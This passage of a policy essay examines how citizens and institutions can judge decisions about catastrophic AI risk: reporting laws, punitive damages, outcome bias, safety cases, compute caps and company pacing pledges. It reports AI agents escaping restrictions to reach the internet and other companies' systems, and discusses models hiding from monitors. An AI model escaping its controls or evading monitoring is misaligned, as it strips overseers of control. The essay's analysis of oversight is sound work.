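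These incidents are also harder for voters to use, because the failures are by companies and voters elect governments. In the laboratory example, the government ran the barriers. Here it decides at most which barriers companies must have, so an incident is only indirect evidence about the government. Voters can judge its response more easily. After the September incidents, Condon reports, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Voters could count that statement for or against him without knowing how the agent got onto the internet.

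### What companies must report

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish most of this. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to report some incidents, but these laws mainly cover serious harm.

| Rules | What companies must report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A yearly summary from 2027, without names |
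| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A yearly report from the office |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | "Serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and major disruption of infrastructure | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No general duty to publish the reports |

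California's definition includes one type of near miss. A company must report a model that deceives it to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, the law mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt. A company needn't report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, unless the theft leads to death or injury. The EU's code covers serious security breaches of this kind and allows five days for a first report, but signing it is voluntary.

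The false murder tip would almost certainly fall outside all three sets of rules, since it hurt nobody and came nowhere near a catastrophe. The agent that got past OpenAI's restrictions is a harder case under California's law. It was in training, not in a test designed to make it misbehave, but OpenAI would be the first to decide whether the agent had deceived it and how much the episode revealed about the risk of catastrophe.

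New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models acting in ways no user had requested, and critical failures of a company's controls, if either showed an increased risk of very serious harm. The amended law follows California's narrower definition.

The deadlines also start only when a company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. If the false tip had been reportable in California, Anthropic could have missed it for eleven weeks and still met the 15-day limit. Like the careless laboratory, a company that monitors its models badly will find fewer incidents, so it will have fewer deadlines to meet.

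Officials will learn more than voters under all these laws. Californians can't get individual reports through a public-records request, and they can't use a yearly summary without names to identify a company that keeps failing. The summary could still help them judge their state government if it included how many incidents officials had investigated and how long the investigations took. Confidentiality has a benefit, as it does in aviation, because companies are likely to admit more in private. But NASA removes the names from its aviation reports and publishes them, so pilots and journalists can at least read what happened.

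### Making near misses expensive

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would have courts act on near misses even if voters don't. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from Shavell's point that a company can't pay for harm greater than its assets. Weil therefore proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems do smaller harm that they can pay for, using punitive damages, which courts can add to a victim's compensation.

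Suppose a weakness in an AI system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage, and a 1 per cent chance of causing a small accident that would cost a victim $1 million. The expected damage from the catastrophe is $10 million. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to the victim's compensation after the small accident, the company's expected punitive damages are also $10 million (1 per cent of $1 billion). A $4 million repair that halved both risks would then save the company $5 million in expected punitive damages, so it would pay for the repair. Without punitive damages, the repair would save it only $5,000.

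American law is an obstacle to such awards. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop for these cases. The award in this example is also a thousand times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

The court would also need to know the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If experts disagreed about whether it was one in a million or one in 10 million, the right award could be $1 billion or $100 million. Weil can reply that regulators and companies already have to guess at this risk, and that a rough charge is better than none. A rough charge does seem better as long as the errors go in both directions, but a jury that has just heard about an accident may well overestimate the danger.

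Weil's proposal, like the voters' count of broken barriers, depends on near misses and catastrophes sharing causes. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would cause no small accidents for a court to punish, so its makers would never pay the charge. Weil accepts that the incentive is strongest where the same precautions reduce both kinds of harm. A near miss that injured nobody would also go unpunished, because no victim could sue. The company must also be able to pay the award, so Weil would require insurance.

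The threat of a billion-dollar award would also give companies a strong reason to hide accidents, while aviation's system works by making it safe to report them. A court could partly reconcile the two by reducing the award for a company that promptly reported its own accident. If the company had a 40 per cent chance of hiding the accident successfully, concealment would cost it $600 million on average, so the reduced award would have to be below that to encourage reporting.

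## Judging the decision instead of the result

Courts that punish near misses and voters who count them are still judging by results, though smaller and more frequent ones. They could instead judge a ruler's decisions by what the ruler knew at the time. Every government decides how to handle dangerous technologies, so voters would have decisions to judge in each term, even if no virus escaped and no barrier failed.

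### Outcome bias

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of other people's decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated this decision more highly when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died.

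This is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death can be fair evidence against a doctor if it suggests the doctor overlooked something. But these students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had, so they could learn nothing new about the decision from the death. When Baron and Hershey asked students whether outcomes should count, the students said no, but outcomes still influenced their judgments.

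The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people, showed each person only one kind of outcome, and found the bias again.

The operation was a good decision because it raised the man's expected remaining life from ten years to 13.8 (92 per cent of 15). Yet eight of every 100 doctors who made the same choice would have seen their patient die.

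When a danger is rare, reckless decisions usually end well, so careless governments avoid disaster almost as often as careful ones. Voters who reward success will therefore reward recklessness nearly as often as care.

### What a fair judgement requires

To judge a decision, voters need to know what information the ruler had, what else the ruler could have done, how much risk the ruler accepted and who bore it. Suppose an engineer tells a mayor in October that the town's dam has a 5 per cent chance of failing over the winter, and that a failure would kill 200 people in the valley below. Lowering the reservoir would reduce the chance to 0.5 per cent but cost farmers $2 million in lost irrigation. The mayor keeps the reservoir full, and the dam holds.

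Lowering the reservoir would have saved nine lives on average (4.5 per cent of 200), at about $220,000 each. American government agencies usually consider a safety measure worthwhile even at more than $10 million per life saved, so by that standard the mayor's decision was terrible. The people in the valley also carried nearly all the risk, while the benefits went to the farmers, who kept their water, and to the mayor, who kept their votes.

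A crack that inspectors find in the spring shouldn't count against the mayor if nobody could have seen it in October. But a mayor who never asked for an engineer's report can't use ignorance as an excuse. The judgment also depends on what else the town could have done. If it could have installed a $50,000 siren that gave most people time to escape, keeping the reservoir full might have been defensible only with the siren.

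This judgement depends on the engineer's estimate of 5 per cent. If another engineer puts the risk at 0.05 per cent, and lowering the reservoir would again reduce it tenfold, the cost rises to about $22 million per life saved and the mayor's decision looks sensible. Residents can decide what a life is worth and whether the valley should bear the risk for the farmers, but they can't tell which engineer is right. Judging by results was supposed to spare them this kind of question, so the lay competence objection applies in full again.

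Citizens can recognise some bad decisions without knowing the exact probability. A mayor who refused to read the report, or left a cheap siren uninstalled, was careless whichever engineer's figures were right. But these failures are also the easiest to disguise, because a mayor can commission a report, publicise it and change nothing.

### Rulers who act for show

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing an official's action and seeing its consequences. Officials can make worse decisions when people see their actions, because they ignore what they know and do what people expect a capable official to do.

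Suppose a serious danger is present in 30 per cent of terms. Half of all officials are able and always judge the danger correctly. The rest see danger half the time, whether or not it exists. No official knows which group they belong to. An official who sees danger should act on it, because it is then about 56 per cent likely to be real. If every official acts only when they see danger, three-quarters of all decisions will be right.

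Now suppose the election comes before anyone learns whether the danger was real, so voters see only what officials did. Of 100 able officials, 30 take precautions, compared with 50 of 100 others. Only 37.5 per cent of those who take precautions are able (30 of 80), against 58 per cent of those who do nothing (70 of 120). Officials who want to look able will therefore do nothing, even when they see danger. Once they all do this, nobody takes precautions in the dangerous terms, and voters can no longer tell able officials from the others.

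If voters saw only whether the decision turned out to be right, officials would have good reason to act on their own information. Prat shows that letting voters see officials' actions does harm only under certain conditions, which depend on how officials get their information. His result is still a problem for anyone who wants to judge decisions on the grounds that catastrophes give voters too few results to judge. The opposite effect is also possible. If people expected danger in 70 per cent of terms, every official would take visible precautions, including those who saw nothing wrong.

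*Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, models a related temptation. In the model, a ruler may know that a popular policy is wrong, and voters may or may not find out before the election. The ruler has a reason to pander when the popular choice carries a lower burden of proof and voters are unlikely to learn which choice was right (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011).

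In a simple version, voters keep a ruler who made the popular choice unless they learn it was wrong, and remove one who made the unpopular choice unless they learn it was right. The ruler is 80 per cent sure that an unpopular precaution is needed.

| Chance that voters learn the truth before the election | Re-election after the unpopular precaution | Re-election after the popular choice |
|---|---|---|
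| 20% | 16% | 84% |
| 62.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 28% |

The ruler does better by taking the precaution only if voters have more than a 62.5 per cent chance of learning the truth, and they seldom learn it when the catastrophe is rare. Voters in Fishman and Klunover's model give the benefit of the doubt to a ruler who acted, but these voters give it to whoever did the popular thing.

Rulers have the most reason to pander when their re-election is in doubt, and American presidents seem to fit this pattern. Newswise reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found presidents most willing to take unpopular positions when their approval was well above or well below average. A president who is nearly certain to win or lose has less to gain from one popular decision.

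Even showing voters the consequences of a decision doesn't always help. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, point out that doing so encourages experts to choose whatever is most likely to prove right, which is a mistake when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. If a dam has a 10 per cent chance of failing, an expert who calls it safe will be right nine times out of ten. But if failure would cost 50 times as much as a precaution, the town should take the precaution.

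### Auditors and safety cases

Citizens who can't check an engineer's figure could rely on an independent auditor to check it. In industries such as nuclear power, operators write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to run. Specialists then look for flaws in it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour more complicated and a rigorous case harder to write.

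In a simple safety case, a developer might argue that a model escapes its isolated computer system in one run in 100 and that monitoring misses one escape in ten, so an unnoticed escape happens once in 1,000 runs. An auditor would have to test both figures and whether the two failures are independent, because a model able to break out may also be good at hiding from the monitor. If monitoring missed every escape, the risk would be one in 100.

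In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them for approval, and dangerous work would continue with official approval. Westover also worries that companies would avoid giving models tasks on which they might misbehave, so the public would know less about what the models can do.

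Who pays the auditor also matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who reported many readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. Similar rules could make AI auditors more independent, but they wouldn't answer Westover's main objection. Rechecking works for smoke because a second inspector can measure it again, and there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

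Safety cases are still worth having if companies publish them. They record what a company knew and what risk it accepted, two of the things citizens need to judge a decision. Publishing them also lets rival experts criticize the reasoning before anything goes wrong.

### Limits fixed in advance

Citizens need much less expertise if somebody sets a limit in advance. The town could paint a red line on the dam, and the mayor could promise to keep the water below it all winter. Engineers would have to decide where to paint the line, but after that any resident with binoculars could see whether the mayor had kept the promise. A fixed line also makes acting for show harder, because the mayor can't choose afterwards which gestures count.

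Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a limit of this kind for AI companies. Each company would publish how it divides its computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and research to make models more capable could use no more than, say, 15 per cent. Their example company uses 64 per cent for such research, which anyone could see is over the cap. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI self-improvement by about a year, which they think would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

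The difficulty is then in defining what counts as capabilities research. Work that makes a model more reliable might count as either capabilities or safety research, and a company near its cap would prefer to call it safety research. A company could also stay under the cap and build something dangerous with the computing power it had left.

Limits that track the danger more closely tend to be harder for citizens to check. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold for hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. The threshold concerns a real danger, but OpenAI had written it, was running the tests and had to interpret the results, so citizens could not check for themselves whether Astra had crossed it.

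The right place for the limit is also uncertain. Westover compares waiting for a dangerous model before acting with driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find the brakes slower than expected. This supports setting limits early, but an early limit is also more likely to stop something harmless, and the politician who imposed it will have to defend it at the next election.

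### Panels of citizens

A small group of citizens could learn enough to judge a technical decision for everyone else. Oregon has sometimes asked about two dozen randomly chosen voters to spend several days questioning both sides of a ballot measure, then write a page for the official voters' pamphlet. Guerrero would give similar groups the power to make laws, but a panel that only advises other voters would leave elections as they are.

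Panels partly solve the problem of ignorance that Downs identified, in which a voter with $1,000 to gain had a reason to study worth only a tenth of a cent. On a panel of 25, each member has about a 16 per cent chance of casting the deciding vote if the others are each equally likely to vote either way. The same $1,000 then gives each member a reason to study worth about $160, apart from any pay for attending.

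A large panel can also be more accurate than its individual members. If each of the 25 has a 60 per cent chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time. But they all hear the same witnesses, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and whoever chooses the witnesses has great influence over the verdict. If a biased choice lowered each member's chance of being right to 40 per cent, the majority would be right only about 15 per cent of the time, even if they still judged independently.

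A panel of residents reviewing the dam could question both engineers and might discover that one of them had never visited it. If both had done careful work and their estimates still differed by a factor of a hundred, the panel would be hardly better able than other residents to choose between them. Those other residents would also have to trust the panel's verdict without having heard the evidence, some of which might be secret.

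### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Weather forecasters earn trust because people can compare thousands of forecasts with the weather. No one can score a forecast of human extinction this way, or a forecast of how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed instead rewarding forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. If each group expects the other to work hard and reason well, its best strategy is to look for the true answer, because the other group will probably be looking for it too.

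For example, two teams that can't communicate might estimate the yearly chance of an escape from the state laboratory under the government's rules and under the opposition's. If both teams answered 0.8 per cent for the government's rules and 0.2 per cent for the opposition's, voters would have an estimate of how risky the opposition's rules would have been, without waiting for an escape. On questions with known answers, Karger and colleagues found that forecasters rewarded for predicting another group's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for being right. They also used the method to estimate how many deaths different Covid-19 policies would prevent.

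Reciprocal scoring can reward conformity, just as Prat's voters do. A forecaster who has good private evidence for a 5 per cent risk, but expects everyone else to repeat a famous estimate of 1 per cent, will earn more by answering 1 per cent. The test on questions with known answers doesn't rule this out for catastrophes. Forecasters have far more experience with ordinary questions, so they have better reason to expect one another to get those right.

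Skilled groups can also continue to disagree widely. In a forecasting tournament that Karger and others ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median among forecasters with outstanding records on ordinary questions was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. A voter would have to choose which group to trust, and the two estimates differ by a factor of about eight.

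### Review by later panels

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill consider having later panels reward or penalise past officials. For instance, a panel could withhold part of a former minister's pension if it found that the minister had taken a reckless risk. Unlike voters, it could penalise officials who had left office before the harm appeared. It could also read papers that were secret at the time. A panel reviewing the Goldsboro accident 20 years later could have read Parker Jones's memo, even though the public couldn't.

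The reward is worth less to an official because it comes so late. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $500,000 in 20 years is worth about $190,000 today. The possible loss is also capped, as Shavell's fines were, because a minister can't lose more than the whole pension, whatever the damage.

Later panels know how things turned out, so outcome bias affects them most strongly. If no catastrophe had happened, a panel might praise a minister who had only been lucky. It could reduce the bias by reading only documents from before the decision, but its members would still know whether there had been a nuclear war. After the worst catastrophes there would be no panel, so an official who risked human extinction would be judged later only if humanity survived.

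### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how much a citizen can learn from these methods. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks from November. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the time would go towards better alignment and protecting the model's weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

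The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the effect much lower. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The group considers this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

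A citizen can conclude from the announcement that Anthropic was willing to say publicly that its safeguards needed to be better before it trained its next model. It is harder to tell what the company gave up, because outsiders will know whether training starts in January only if the company tells them, and they don't know whether it would otherwise have started in November. Amodei hasn't given a measurable standard of security or alignment that the company must reach before it starts training, so outsiders also can't tell whether the delay worked.

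The announcement is some evidence about the company's character. If 60 per cent of careful companies and 30 per cent of careless ones would make such an announcement, a citizen who was 50 per cent confident that Anthropic is careful should become 67 per cent confident. But if the public comes to expect careful companies to announce delays, careless ones will announce them too, as in Prat's model, and the next announcement will be weaker evidence.

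A citizen can learn even less about whether the decision was good from the figure of 2 to 3 days. It comes from a model of AI progress that most people can't check, made by a group that wants a pause in AI research and so may see any smaller step as inadequate. It also measures how much later dangerous models will arrive, not how much safer they will be. If 100 extra people made the AI model's weights much harder to steal, the six weeks could be worthwhile even if they delayed nothing. The estimate is still strong evidence against any claim that the six weeks amount to a six-week slowdown in AI.

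Anthropic's other new commitment is more like a red line on the dam. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that applying this rule throughout the period of fastest progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates a 37-day delay to superintelligence. These figures agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent evidence.

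People who fear advanced AI judge the 14-day wait differently. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and useful practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. A citizen can't settle that dispute, but could tell whether Anthropic had kept its promise if someone inside the company were free to report a breach.

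### OpenAI's halt test and safety reviews

OpenAI's promises are easier to test in some respects. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes what OpenAI set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model moves from isolated research to use by staff and then to public release, and must pass a safety review before each move. During research, the company's strongest models keep trying to break out of the isolated system so that engineers can find its weaknesses. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the control system fails.

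The halt is easy for a layperson to understand. An outside observer could give the order and see whether the output had stopped after 35 seconds. A safety case needs expert judgment, but it covers the whole chain of events, while the timed halt tests only the last step.

When OpenAI's agent reached the public chatbot on 20 September, the company's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. A 35-second halt would have made little difference if most of that time was spent deciding what to do. OpenAI now stops work automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. If detection still took 15 minutes, it would take about 25 times as long as the halt. A citizen who wants to know how quickly the company can contain a model should therefore ask about detection first.

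| Commitment | What outsiders could recognise | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The January start, if the company announces it | Mainly Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A breach, if someone inside reports it | Anthropic, and perhaps evaluators working inside the company |
| OpenAI's 35-second halt | Success or failure in a witnessed test | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safety reviews | The reasoning, if the company publishes it | OpenAI's safety advisers and a board committee, with outside testers before the release of its most capable models |

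OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from daily work than the engineers are, but it still belongs to the organisation whose decisions it judges. Outside testing comes mainly before public release, though OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations, but only after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test in July and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

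Some people want the checks to be predictable as well as independent. After earlier slowdowns in the summer, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments before training, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and independent evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

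Lifland's group disagrees with Amodei about how far to slow AI down but supports all three requirements. Their agreement helps citizens, who can't judge the risk themselves but can see that both critics and a company that would have to obey the rules want outside checks. Citizens can ask candidates for Congress whether they would vote for those checks, then look up how the winners voted.
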